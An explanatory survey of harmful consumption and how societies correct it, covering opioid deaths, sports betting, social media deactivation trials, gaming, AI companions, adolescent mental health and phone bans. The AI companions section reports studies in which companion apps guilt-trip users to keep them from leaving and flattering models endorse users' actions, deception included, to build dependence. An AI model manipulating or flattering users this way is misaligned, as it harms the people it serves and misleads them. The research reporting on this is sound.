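A drug can still bring about a correction if the harm stays lower. It may even have an advantage over customs, because a society would not need a separate custom for each product if one drug reduced the desire for several. In a small trial, semaglutide reduced drinking in people with alcohol problems. Such a drug could also weaken desires that people want to keep, and nobody has followed users long enough to know whether it does.

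### Opioid deaths

American doctors prescribed opioids much more freely after Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin in 1996. As pills became harder to get, many users turned to heroin, and from about 2013 dealers increasingly supplied fentanyl. Deaths from all drug overdoses rose about 520 per cent between 1999 and 2023, according to CDC's *About Overdose Prevention*.

US overdose deaths peaked at 112,418 in the 12 months to August 2023 and had fallen 40.5 per cent by the 12 months to April 2026, to an estimated 66,937 (Dasgupta, 2026, *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths*). In November the White House announced a fall of about 41.5 per cent, which from the same peak would mean roughly 65,800 deaths a year (WGCU, 2026, *As overdose deaths fall, White House makes misleading claims*). The death rate is still more than three times its 1999 level.

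Nearly all of the latest decline in US overdose deaths was in deaths involving opioids. The estimates in CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) imply that total overdose deaths fell by 11,340 from 2024 to 2025, and deaths involving opioids by 10,732. Overdose deaths still rose by 10 per cent or more in New Mexico, Arizona and Colorado that year, and Jennings (2026), in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*, counts 430 counties where reported deaths rose.

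Overdose deaths had fallen to about 81,300 in 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office. That decline accounts for about two-thirds of the drop from the peak to April 2026, which contradicts the White House's claim that most of the gains came in the last 18 months. The White House credits border security and attacks on drug gangs. Researchers interviewed by WGCU credit earlier policies, including wider access to health care and to naloxone, a drug that reverses an overdose, and a deal with China over the chemicals used to make fentanyl. They also say that progress has continued under Trump.

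Those policies are not certain causes either. A simple identity helps to sort the candidates:

deaths per year = number of users × chance that a user dies that year

A 40 per cent fall in overdose deaths could mean 40 per cent fewer users, a 40 per cent lower risk for each user, or a fall of about 23 per cent in both. Naloxone, treatment and weaker fentanyl all lower the risk. The fentanyl powder that American authorities seized in 2024 was considerably less pure than the year before. Deaths fell in Canada at about the same time, which points to changes in supply rather than any one country's policy. The number of users would fall if fewer young people started, but also as existing users died. About a quarter of a million people have died of overdoses since the peak, many of them presumably among those at greatest risk, and a decline that results from their deaths is not a correction by society.

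The pandemic makes these trends harder to interpret. Dasgupta cites an estimate that up to 49 per cent of the increase in overdose deaths in 2020 could be due to Covid and the restrictions it brought. Homicides are also heading for a 46 per cent fall from their 2022 peak, which naloxone can't explain, so the declines in homicides and overdose deaths may both partly reflect a return to normal life. Dasgupta also warns against attributing the 2023 turning point to a single outside cause. The national turn combined many local ones, with deaths peaking in eight states in 2020, 17 in 2021 and another 20 before the middle of 2023.

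If weaker drugs explain much of the fall, it could reverse quickly. According to PBS (2026), one laboratory identified 27 new drugs in 2025 and 23 in less than five months of 2026. They include cychlorphine, which may be up to ten times as strong as fentanyl. Dealers mix it into other drugs without telling buyers. Planned cuts to Medicaid, the largest funder of addiction treatment, could also raise the risk.

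### Sports betting after 2018

A society can lose a protective rule for reasons that have little to do with the harm it guards against, as the United States did with sports betting. Most states had long forbidden it, and a federal law of 1992 barred them from legalising it, with a few exceptions such as Nevada. The Supreme Court struck down that law in 2018, ruling that Congress may not dictate what states legalise. The Court left the question of harm to legislators, many of whom wanted the tax revenue.

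Legal sports bets rose from $4.8 billion in 2017 to about $148 billion in 2024 (Sasaki, Cohen and Rose-Berman, *Sensible sports betting*, 2026). By then 39 states had legalised sports betting, and bettors now place 94 per cent of bets online. Drinking recovered only gradually after Prohibition, but sports betting became legal just as phone betting arrived. Bookmakers in 1992 worked in Las Vegas or behind a bar, whereas they can now take bets by phone and send customers offers during a game.

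The states legalised at different times, so researchers can compare them. In *Sports Betting Across Borders*, Goss and Mangrum (2026) find that legalisation increased spending at sportsbooks roughly tenfold and drew in about 3.1 per cent of the population. The share of people behind on a debt rose by 0.3 percentage points from a base of 10.7 per cent. If all of that increase came from the new bettors, their own rate rose by:

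0.3 ÷ 0.031 ≈ 10 percentage points

One of their results fits this badly. In counties within 15 miles of a state with legal betting, spending rose by only 14 per cent as much as in the legal states, but delinquency rose by nearly 0.2 points, about two-thirds as much. If betting caused the increases in both places and did similar damage per dollar, delinquency in the border counties should have risen by only about 0.04 points. Either the people who cross a border to bet are unusually vulnerable, or the estimates are imprecise or reflect something besides betting.

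Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio (2024), in *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling*, used credit records to study bankruptcy. Their estimate of the increase where online betting is legal has changed over time. Sasaki and colleagues give 28 per cent, from the 2024 version; Michigan Public's *When legal sports betting surges, so do Americans' financial problems* (2026) gives 10 per cent, from a 2025 version; and *Online Sports Betting Significantly Worsens Financial Health, Study Suggests*, from the advocacy site Daily Citizen, gives a more recent figure of about 25 per cent. That last figure equals one extra bankruptcy per 10,000 consumers. With 3.1 per cent of people taking up betting, this would be about one bankruptcy for every 300 new bettors, which is believable.

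The effect on credit scores is harder to believe. The journal version of *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling* finds that average scores fell by 0.7 points after any legal betting began, but by about 12 points when states that already had betting shops allowed online betting. Common credit scores run from 300 to 850. If 3.1 per cent of people caused a 12-point fall in the average, they would have lost an average of nearly 390 points each. Even if one adult in ten bet online, the loss would have been 120 points each. Goss and Mangrum's estimate, a fall of about one point in the median score, looks more realistic. The studies agree that scores fell, and online access seems to do more damage than betting in person, but the size of the effect is still uncertain.

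Baker, Balthrop and colleagues (2024), in *Gambling Away Stability*, find that sports betting reduced savings and did not replace other gambling or other spending. University of Michigan's Ford School (2026) puts the loss at $0.99 of net savings for every extra dollar bet, and at $3.07 among households with low savings, which also borrow. In the terms of the earlier example, betting was a close substitute for saving. The industry replies that many customers used to bet with illegal bookmakers, and bank records would not identify those who paid in cash. One study that Sasaki and colleagues cite finds that, after legalisation, mental health improved among men aged 18 to 24 but worsened among those aged 30 to 34.

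The share of Americans who call legal sports betting bad for society rose from 34 per cent in 2022 to 43 per cent in 2025, and among men under 30 it rose from 22 to 47 per cent. Young men are among the most frequent bettors, so many of them may be in a collective trap, betting only because their friends do. Alternatively, the young men who object may not be the ones who bet.

Betting has still kept growing, to nearly $167 billion in 2025, according to *NY Fed Report Shows Dire Consequences Of Legal Sports Betting*. Companies earn the most from their heaviest losers, and at one sportsbook 0.5 per cent of customers provided more than 70 per cent of revenue. Some betting is also moving to prediction markets, where users buy contracts on the result of a game. The companies that run these markets claim to answer only to a federal regulator. CBS News' *Kalshi loses appeal to prevent Maryland from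 enforcing state gambling laws* reports a 2–1 ruling against one of them, but courts elsewhere have disagreed. State rules may therefore end up covering only part of the betting market.

### Comparing the delays

The dates below are for the United States. The dates for first mass use and for recognition are judgements, and someone else could place them a decade earlier or later.

| | First mass use | Official recognition of harm | Peak | Latest level |
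|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | about 1920 | 1964 | about 42% of adults, mid-1960s | 9.1% in 2025 |
| Calorie-dense food, measured by obesity | 1970s | late 1990s | about 42% of adults, 2017–18 | about 40% in 2021–23 |
| Opioids, measured by all overdose deaths | late 1990s | about 2011 | 112,418 in the year to August 2023 | 66,937 in the year to April 2026 |
| Online sports betting | after 2018 | still in dispute | none yet | $167 billion in bets in 2025 |

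Official recognition took roughly 45 years for tobacco, 25 for food and 15 for opioids, but faster recognition has not reliably led to faster reductions in harm. Smoking began to fall almost as soon as the Surgeon General's report came out, though that was 14 years after the first strong evidence. Obesity kept rising for about 20 years after the warnings, and overdose deaths for about 12.

Cigarettes are the only product here with a long, sustained decline. The smoking rate fell to half its peak about 85 years after 1920, fairly close to Graham's estimate of 100 years. Overdose deaths fell by 40 per cent in under three years, but that isn't a faster correction of the same kind. An overdose kills at once, so deaths respond immediately to changes in the drugs or in rescue. By contrast, lung cancer deaths would have kept rising for years even if every smoker had quit in 1964.

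The delays also overlap. In 2020, one in eight American adults still smoked, obesity was near its peak, overdose deaths were climbing and online betting was spreading from state to state. At least four shortcuts were therefore uncorrected at once, not counting any screen-based ones other than betting.

Projecting these dates forward would be a mistake, because betting is too new to show a long delay. The rows also measure different things. The number of smokers measures use, obesity is a bodily result with several causes, and overdose deaths can fall while the number of people taking drugs stays the same.

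Like the historical cases, national trends mix several causes. Sixty years of American smoking data reflect the Surgeon General's warning, dozens of tax rises, a change in who smokes and the arrival of vaping. Comparing states, as the betting studies do, removes whatever affected the whole country, such as the pandemic, but estimates can still differ as widely as a one-point and a twelve-point fall in credit scores.

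## Field experiments on social media, games and AI companions

An experiment can show what a particular app does to its users, which national statistics can't. Researchers pick some users at random, pay them to stop or cut down, and compare them with users who carried on. A difference between the two groups should come from the app. Dozens of such trials exist for social media, but far fewer for games and AI companions.

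### Telling a shortcut from a pastime

People spend many hours on both hedonic shortcuts and valued pastimes, so researchers can't tell the two apart by hours of use alone. Researchers also need to know what users think of that time and what effects it has.

| What researchers can measure | Valued pastime | Hedonic shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Use when people can set limits in advance | about the same | lower |
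| Mood after some weeks without it | worse | the same or better |
| Price for removing it for everybody | people want compensation | people would pay |
| The result the motive served, such as friendship | improves | stays the same or gets worse |

A product can look like a pastime by one measure and a shortcut by another. For example, a good novel may keep a reader up later than planned and still be the best part of their week. *Before You Scroll Again*, a 2026 paper on regretted phone use, cites a finding by Reinecke and Hofmann that more than half of social media sessions conflict with another important goal. But some of those sessions may still be worthwhile, such as a break from working on a tax return.

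In *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) suggests that some products are "Wasting Time Goods", which people choose to use but would pay little or nothing to keep. In his national survey, the median Facebook user would pay $5 a month to use the site but wanted $99 a month to give it up. For most goods, people ask about twice as much to give something up as they would pay for it. Sunstein thinks some of the low offers were protests against a fee for something that had always been free. The gap was also large for WhatsApp ($10 and $100), which many people need for messages from their families, so a large gap alone isn't evidence that a product is a hedonic shortcut.

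### Use beyond what people planned

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) provide the most detailed measurement of self-control problems. They recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers between spring and July 2020. Participants initially spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these apps and browsers.

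The researchers randomly gave 60 per cent of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on their apps. Any change to a limit took effect the next day, so people had to decide before they were tempted. Limits were optional, but in the last weeks of the study 78 per cent of this group still had limits that would have cut their original use. The tool reduced use of the six apps by an average of 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. When the researchers offered money to switch it off for three weeks, participants gave up an average of $4.20 to keep it.

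Separately, the researchers offered a quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use during one three-week period. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the next three weeks, when no money was offered, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. This suggests that social media use is a habit, in the sense that using it less now makes people want it less later.

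The estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of use combines the two results:

1. In the first three weeks, the limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day. The researchers assume that the limits removed the whole self-control problem.
2. From the payments, they estimate that an extra minute a day for three weeks adds 0.34 minutes a day in the next three weeks and 0.10 in the three after that. The total over all later periods is about 0.49.
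3. Each minute that people permanently stop using therefore saves another 0.49 through weaker habit, which saves a further 0.49 × 0.49, and so on.

long-run reduction = 24.3 × (1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + …) = 24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes

Those 48 minutes are 31 per cent of 153. Only about half of this reduction was observed, and the rest comes from the model. Without the model's habit step, the estimate would be about 16 per cent. The model also predicts that the effect of the limits should grow as habits weaken, but the observed effect shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day by the last week. The researchers suggest that people's motivation to use the limits may have faded.

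Other assumptions would raise the estimate. Participants could often override their limits after a delay, so the limits may have removed only part of the problem. Most of the alternative calculations also gave larger effects. The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and the six apps did not include TikTok. *Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), still relies on this experiment.

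The 31 per cent is also an average, and the effect varies widely between people. In the model, it is below 10 minutes a day for about a quarter of participants and above 100 minutes for 13 per cent. At the start, 42 per cent said they used their phones the right amount. Even people with self-control problems may be happy with much of their use.

The payments also tested Becker and Murphy's theory that addicts plan ahead. Participants learned about the money three weeks before it became available. According to the model, consistent planners would have immediately cut down by about 16 minutes a day, because a weaker habit would make the money easier to earn. In the second half of those three weeks, participants cut down by only about 2 minutes a day. Yet they understood the habit, since they predicted quite accurately how long the effect of the payments would last.

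### A month without Facebook

If people use social media more than they would like, they might feel better after leaving. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues recruited 2,743 Facebook users and asked how much money they would need to leave for a month. Of those who wanted less than $102, a random half were paid to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. They became happier, more satisfied with their lives, and less anxious and depressed than the other half. The improvement was about 0.09 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores are spread. They also knew less about politics.

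The researchers asked the people who had left how much they would need to be paid to stay away for another month. The median was still about $86, compared with $100 before. Sunstein finds it puzzling that they wanted so much money to repeat a month that had made them happier. Some may have stuck close to their first figure. Others may have missed things that questions about mood don't capture, such as news or contact with relatives, and thought a little unhappiness was worth it.

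A much larger trial, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), found smaller effects. Meta, which owns both platforms, invited users to take part before the 2020 American election. The main samples had 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. A random 27 per cent received $150 to stay away for six weeks, and the rest received $25 to stay away for one. Because everyone left for at least a week, both groups had some reason to expect a benefit, so wishful answers are less likely to explain a difference between them.

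| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in mood, in standard deviations | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Reduction in use of the app, minutes a day | 37 | 20 |
| Reduction in total app use, minutes a day | 9 | close to none |

These effects are small. The improvement from leaving Facebook would move a person from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile for mood, and is roughly a fifth of the average effect of psychological treatments such as mindfulness training. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. Leaving Instagram had a larger effect among women aged 18 to 24, 0.111, but the researchers had not planned this comparison. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study.

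People who left Instagram spent all of the time they saved on other apps (bottom row of the table). In the terms of the ten-hour example, one app is a very close substitute for another. The trial compared Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and the rest, so it can't show how people would feel with no social media at all.

Reviews that pool smaller trials have produced different results. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* combines 35 experiments with 7,160 people and finds that restricting social media reduced symptoms of depression by 0.22 standard deviations and improved well-being by 0.36. In *The effects of social media restriction*, Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025) put the gain in well-being at 0.17 and call this "only weak support" for restricting use. PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* reports on another review that found no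 significant effect on good moods, bad moods or life satisfaction.

The larger pooled estimates are probably too high. Small trials that find no effect are less likely to be published, and people who know they have given something up may report feeling better because they expect to. The two Meta samples together are about five times as large as the 35 experiments combined, and their effects are much smaller. But many of the small trials restricted several apps at once, which left people fewer substitutes and may explain part of the difference.

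Most of these trials also involved young adults in rich countries. *Testing the casual impact of social media reduction around the globe* describes a planned trial in which more than 8,000 people in 23 countries would reduce their social media use for two weeks.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

In all these trials, people left while most of their friends stayed, so the trials could not show whether users were in a collective trap. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* with more than 1,000 American college students. For each of three situations, they asked every student to put a price on giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Some students' answers could determine what happened to their accounts, which gave them a reason to be honest.

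| Average price for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | would need $55 | would need $47 |
| Leave when the other students taking part have been paid to leave | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| Have all the students taking part leave, including oneself | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to leave the platform if others stayed, but would have paid $24 for everyone to leave. About 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users were willing to pay something for everyone to leave.

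To see why people stay, count a world without TikTok as zero. Using TikTok while others use it is then worth −$24. Staying off it while others use it is $55 worse:

−24 − 55 = −$79

Both figures are negative, but using the app is less bad than not using it. For Instagram, the figures are −$6 for using it and −$53 for not using it. A tool for setting limits would not reveal this problem. When the researchers asked students why they still used the apps, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

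In the middle row, students still wanted $39 to leave TikTok after the others had gone, even though they would pay for everyone to leave. One reason is that TikTok would still be full of videos from the rest of the world, which students could enjoy while disliking what the app does to life on campus. Bursztyn and colleagues add that some people may value having what others don't.

They also checked whether students were just expressing disapproval of phones or big technology companies. They asked another group the same questions about map apps, and on average that group wanted to be paid before they would agree to everyone losing access to the apps.

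The study's main weakness is its sample. Only 57 per cent of those who started the TikTok survey and 46 per cent of those who started the Instagram survey agreed to join the deactivation study, and people who dislike an app may be more willing to leave it. The main analysis also excluded students who failed attention checks or regretted their answers, although including them gave similar results. Students thought there was about a 45 per cent chance that the mass departure from Instagram would happen. That could have made their answers less careful, but those who thought it more likely were even keener for everyone to leave.

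If these prices are roughly right, trials in which people leave on their own underestimate what a group could gain by leaving together. The prices also help explain Sunstein's puzzle, since the $86 was the price of a second month away while everybody else stayed on Facebook.

### Games and young men's work

The main worry about games is that they draw young men away from work. Between 2000 and 2015, American men aged 21 to 30 reduced their paid work by 12 per cent, and men aged 31 to 55 by 8 per cent. In *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (2017), Aguiar, Bils and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the difference was due to better games.

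The researchers had no experiment, so they used a national survey in which people record how they spend a day. They estimated how much time spent on each activity grows when people have more leisure. For young men, 1 per cent more leisure was associated with over 2 per cent more gaming and other recreational computer use. Between 2004–07 and 2012–15, young men's leisure rose by about 4 per cent, so their computer time should have risen by roughly 10 per cent. It rose by more than half, to about five hours a week. The researchers attributed the excess to better technology and calculated how much more attractive this made leisure compared with work.

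"Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men" estimates that better games and computers reduced young men's working hours by 1.5 to 3 per cent, or 36 to 72 minutes in a 40-hour week. That would account for 38 to 79 per cent of the difference between the decline in young men's hours and the smaller decline in older men's.

The method attributes any unexplained growth in gaming to better technology. The economist Gray Kimbrough objected in *Xboxes and Ex-workers?* that gaming had also become more acceptable for adults, which would raise gaming time even if games hadn't improved. Men who lose their jobs for other reasons also have more time to play. Abraham and Kearney (2020) reviewed the decline in American employment and considered trade with China and industrial robots the most important causes. Young men's employment recovered in the late 2010s, while games continued to improve.

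Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that games are a harmful shortcut. Aguiar and colleagues note that young men's reported happiness rose over this period, even though they worked less and were more likely to live with their parents. This could mean that games are a good use of their time, or that the harm will come later, when they have less experience and lower wages, and a survey of current happiness can't show which.

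Experimental evidence suggests that video games can improve mood. During the pandemic, Japanese shops sold scarce consoles by lottery, which in effect assigned them at random among the people who entered. Egami, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Causal effect of video gaming on mental well-being in Japan 2020–2022*, used survey responses from 97,602 people and found that owning a console improved mental well-being by 0.1 to 0.6 standard deviations. Even the low end is larger than the gain from leaving Facebook in the Meta trial. But people who entered the lotteries already wanted a console, and many were stuck at home, so the effect may differ for other people or in normal times.

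The Oxford psychologist Andrew Przybylski and his colleagues persuaded games companies to share records of people's actual playing time. In *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (2022), they followed 38,935 players of seven games and found that changes in playing time had little or no effect on how people felt. The few people who play compulsively may not have agreed to take part, so the study is better evidence about ordinary players than about them.

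### AI companions and flattering chatbots

AI companions are chatbots that act as friends or partners. They fit the definition of a hedonic shortcut unusually well because they can supply the feeling of company without another person. The important questions are whether they reduce loneliness and, if so, whether they do it by helping people find human company or by replacing it.

AI companions seem to help with loneliness for an hour or a week. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to one reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching videos. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the benefit.

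Longer trials are less encouraging. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial of 981 adults run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers assigned participants to nine groups, which varied by whether ChatGPT used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and by whether participants discussed personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The differences between groups were small and depended on how much people used it. By the end, people who chose to use it most were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it.

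The ChatGPT trial can't show that chatbots make people lonely, although newspapers reported that they do. The researchers did not randomly assign how much people used ChatGPT, so lonely people may have used it more, and there was no comparison group without a chatbot. The trial is better evidence that the choice of voice or topic matters little for people who chat for a few minutes a day.

Kirk and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the attraction itself in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered a language model internally to make its behavior more or less relationship-seeking, and randomly assigned versions to 3,532 people across several studies. People liked the relationship-seeking versions at first, but the appeal declined over a month while signs of attachment grew. A month of regular use had no detectable benefit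 for psychological or social health. This resembles the separation of wanting from liking that Robinson and Berridge describe in addiction, although the evidence here comes from questionnaires and choices, not measurements of the dopamine system.

In a trial by Li and colleagues, *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot in reducing loneliness over time?* (2026), about 300 first-year university students spent two weeks exchanging daily messages with a randomly chosen fellow student or a supportive chatbot, or writing a brief journal. Students who messaged another student became less lonely, while the chatbot reduced loneliness no more than the journal did. New students are surrounded by people who also want friends, so a chatbot might compare better for someone who is housebound.

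Companies can make AI companions harder to leave without making them more enjoyable. De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps and found that around four in ten of the apps' replies used emotional pressure, such as making the user feel guilty for going. In experiments with about 3,300 American adults, people who received such replies sent up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the effect. A company that measured only time spent would count this design as a success.

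Flattery is a subtler problem because people enjoy it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone. In experiments with about 2,400 people, those who discussed a conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

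A friend's approval normally carries some information, because the friend might have disapproved. Approval from a model that nearly always approves can feel the same but carries almost no information. The experiments measured what people intended to do after one conversation, so it is unclear whether real friendships suffer. The first three tests in the table might not detect this harm, since satisfied users have no reason to limit their use. Only the fourth, which measures the result itself, is likely to detect it.

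### The dispute over harm to adolescents

Researchers disagree most sharply about teenagers. The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt believe that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in mental illness among young people since the early 2010s. The share of American girls aged 12 to 17 who had a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 12 per cent in 2011 to 29 per cent in 2021. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), Haidt argues that phones replaced play and sleep, and that girls suffer most because social media exposes them to constant comparison.

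Przybylski, Amy Orben and Candice Odgers doubt that the evidence supports a claim this large. Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being. Odgers, reviewing Haidt's book in Nature, wrote that researchers had looked for large effects and mostly found no effects, small ones or mixed results. She added that young people who are already struggling may use social media more, which would produce a correlation even if social media did no harm.

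Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Explaining 0.4 per cent of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues reanalysed some of the same surveys in 2022, looking only at girls and social media instead of everyone and all screens, and found correlations nearer 0.2. If one person's use is a standard deviation above average and another's is a standard deviation below, the expected gap in their well-being is twice the correlation. That is about 0.13 standard deviations on the first figure and 0.4 on the second.

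A small average effect can also mean serious harm for some teenagers. Suppose 10 per cent of teenagers are depressed enough to need treatment, and that scores follow a bell curve. If everyone's mood fell by 0.1 standard deviations, about 12 per cent would need treatment. The average would fall by the same amount if one teenager in ten lost a full standard deviation and the rest lost nothing. Deseret News (2026) reports that, across 47 countries, well-being was much lower among 15-year-olds who spent over seven hours a day on social media than among those who spent less than one hour. This could be because harm is concentrated among heavy users, or because unhappy teenagers spend more time online.

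Other parts of teenagers' lives seem to matter more than social media. According to the World Happiness Report (2026), girls in Britain and Ireland with a strong sense of belonging at school are more satisfied with their lives than those with a weak one, and this gap is four times as large as the gap between light and heavy users of social media. Across all 47 countries, it is six times as large. But these are also correlations, and Haidt could reply that phones are one reason pupils feel they don't belong.

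The experiments don't resolve the dispute, because hardly any studied teenagers. All the trials Burnell and colleagues reviewed used college students or adults. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson concluded from his 2024 review that such experiments show no reliable benefit from cutting down on social media. *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments*, a post on the shoresofacademia blog, which strongly favours Haidt and Twenge, objects that he counted temporary withdrawal symptoms as evidence against a benefit and mixed depression with vaguer measures of well-being. The objection about withdrawal has some force for trials that last only a few days, when people may still be missing the app.

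Haidt's best argument is that the harm is collective. If phones changed how a whole class spends its afternoons, a trial in which one girl gives up Instagram would find little benefit even if the app had done great damage. The closest evidence comes from Facebook's spread in 2004 and 2005, when whole American colleges got access at different times. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin found in 2022 that students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived. This supports Haidt on the direction of the effect, but the effect is modest, and Facebook had no news feed when it first spread.

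From 2008 to 2022, psychological distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 standard deviations, more than four times the effect of Facebook's arrival on campuses. Today's apps may do more damage than early Facebook did, and they reach children at younger ages, but no experiment has yet measured either effect. Orben and colleagues have planned a trial in Bradford, England, that would restrict social media for whole year groups of pupils aged 12 to 15, so that friends cut down together.

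## Evaluations of recent bans and limits

A school phone ban changes the rules for a whole group of friends at once, as the Bradford researchers plan to do with social media. Governments have also set minimum ages for social media, limited children's gaming, and begun to regulate the design of apps and chatbots. For most of these rules, there are at most a few months of evidence on whether harm fell afterward.

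### Phones in schools

The largest study comes from the United States, where many schools make pupils lock their phones in a pouch for the day. *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026) compared changes at schools that adopted pouches with changes at other schools over the same years. The data covered about 4,600 schools, according to The 74's *Five Things to Know About Largest Cell Phone Ban Study* (2026).

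The pouches reduced pupils' phone use. According to Particle.news' *Largest U.S. Study Finds Phone Pouches Cut Use*, teachers reported that personal phone use in class fell from about 61 to 13 per cent. GPS signals from devices on school grounds fell by only about 30 per cent by the third year, but some of the remaining signals probably came from teachers' phones and phones that weren't in use.

Average test scores hardly changed, with small gains in high schools and small losses in middle schools. Brian Jacob, one of the researchers, suggested to the Ford School that pupils may have gone back to older distractions such as talking, passing notes and daydreaming.

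In the first year after schools adopted phone pouches, pupils' well-being fell and disciplinary incidents rose. In later years the effect on well-being became positive and the disciplinary problems faded. Researchers who stopped after a year would have concluded that pouches make pupils unhappy. But only schools that adopted pouches early have data for later years, and they may have been keener on the policy than other schools.

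Studies from other countries have found different effects on grades. Beland and Murphy (2016), in *Ill Communication*, looked at 91 English schools and found that exam results at 16 rose by about 0.06 standard deviations after a ban, and by 0.14 among the weakest pupils. Kessel and colleagues (2020) did a similar analysis in Sweden and found no effect, with estimates precise enough to rule out even small gains. Sungu and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with nearly 17,000 college students in India, in which some classes had to hand in their phones. Grades in those classes rose by 0.086 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile.

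The results on mental health differ even more. Abrahamsson (2024) studied Norwegian middle schools that introduced bans in different years and found less bullying and about 60 per cent fewer visits by girls to specialists for psychological symptoms. That drop in visits is surprisingly large for a rule that applies only during lessons and breaks. Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared 20 English schools that restricted phones with 10 that allowed them and found no difference in well-being. Pupils at the restrictive schools used their phones about 40 minutes less during school, but their total use did not reliably differ. The study compared schools at a single point in time, and schools with worse problems may have been more likely to adopt strict rules.

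School takes up about a fifth of a teenager's waking hours, assuming 6.5-hour days and 180 days a year. Even a ban that every pupil obeys does not restrict phone use in the evenings, on weekends or during holidays. Small effects from school bans are therefore weak evidence both that phones are harmless and that a broader ban would do much good.

### Australia's minimum age

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required platforms including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Companies that don't comply can be fined, but children and parents can't. Children can still watch anything a platform shows without a login.

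The number of accounts restricted under Australia's under-16 social media ban greatly exaggerates the change in children's lives. *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, from eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, covers only the first half of December. Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban* reports more than 300,000 further accounts by March 2026. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15, and a parent of each, just before the law took effect and about three months later.

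| | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account in recent use on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who said most people their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who said those without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

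Australia has roughly 1.9 million children of these ages, so the fall in the first row means about 200,000 fewer children with an active account. Platforms had removed more than 20 times that many accounts. Many of the removed accounts must have been duplicates or dormant, and some children opened new ones.

Children could keep their accounts with little effort. Half of those who still had accounts said the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age, and 37 per cent had listed their age as 16 or over. eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* describes platforms that let children repeat the same age check until they passed.

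In an independent evaluation, *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) reached a similar but less certain conclusion. They followed 408 adolescents and found that more than 85 per cent of those under 16 still used restricted platforms. Between 15 and 19 per cent had used a fake account, between 9 and 29 per cent had used someone else's, and 2 or 3 per cent had hidden their location with a VPN or proxy server.

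To isolate the law's effect, Barnes and colleagues compared adolescents just under 16 with those just over it, who should be alike except that the law covers only the younger ones. The difference in daily use was about 5 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −92 to +83, so the result rules out almost nothing. The comparison included only 87 adolescents, and the researchers had planned the study to detect a difference of 45 points. It also covers the ages at which the law is likely to have the least effect, since software that estimates age from a face has trouble telling 15 from 16, and the two groups share many friends.

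A cruder comparison is more favourable to the law. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 per cent among 14- and 15-year-olds, while it rose from 80 to 89 per cent among those aged 16 and over. If the younger group would otherwise have followed the older one, the law cut their daily use by about 18 percentage points. But the older group had only about 100 people, so their increase may be partly chance, and use among 12- and 13-year-olds hardly changed.

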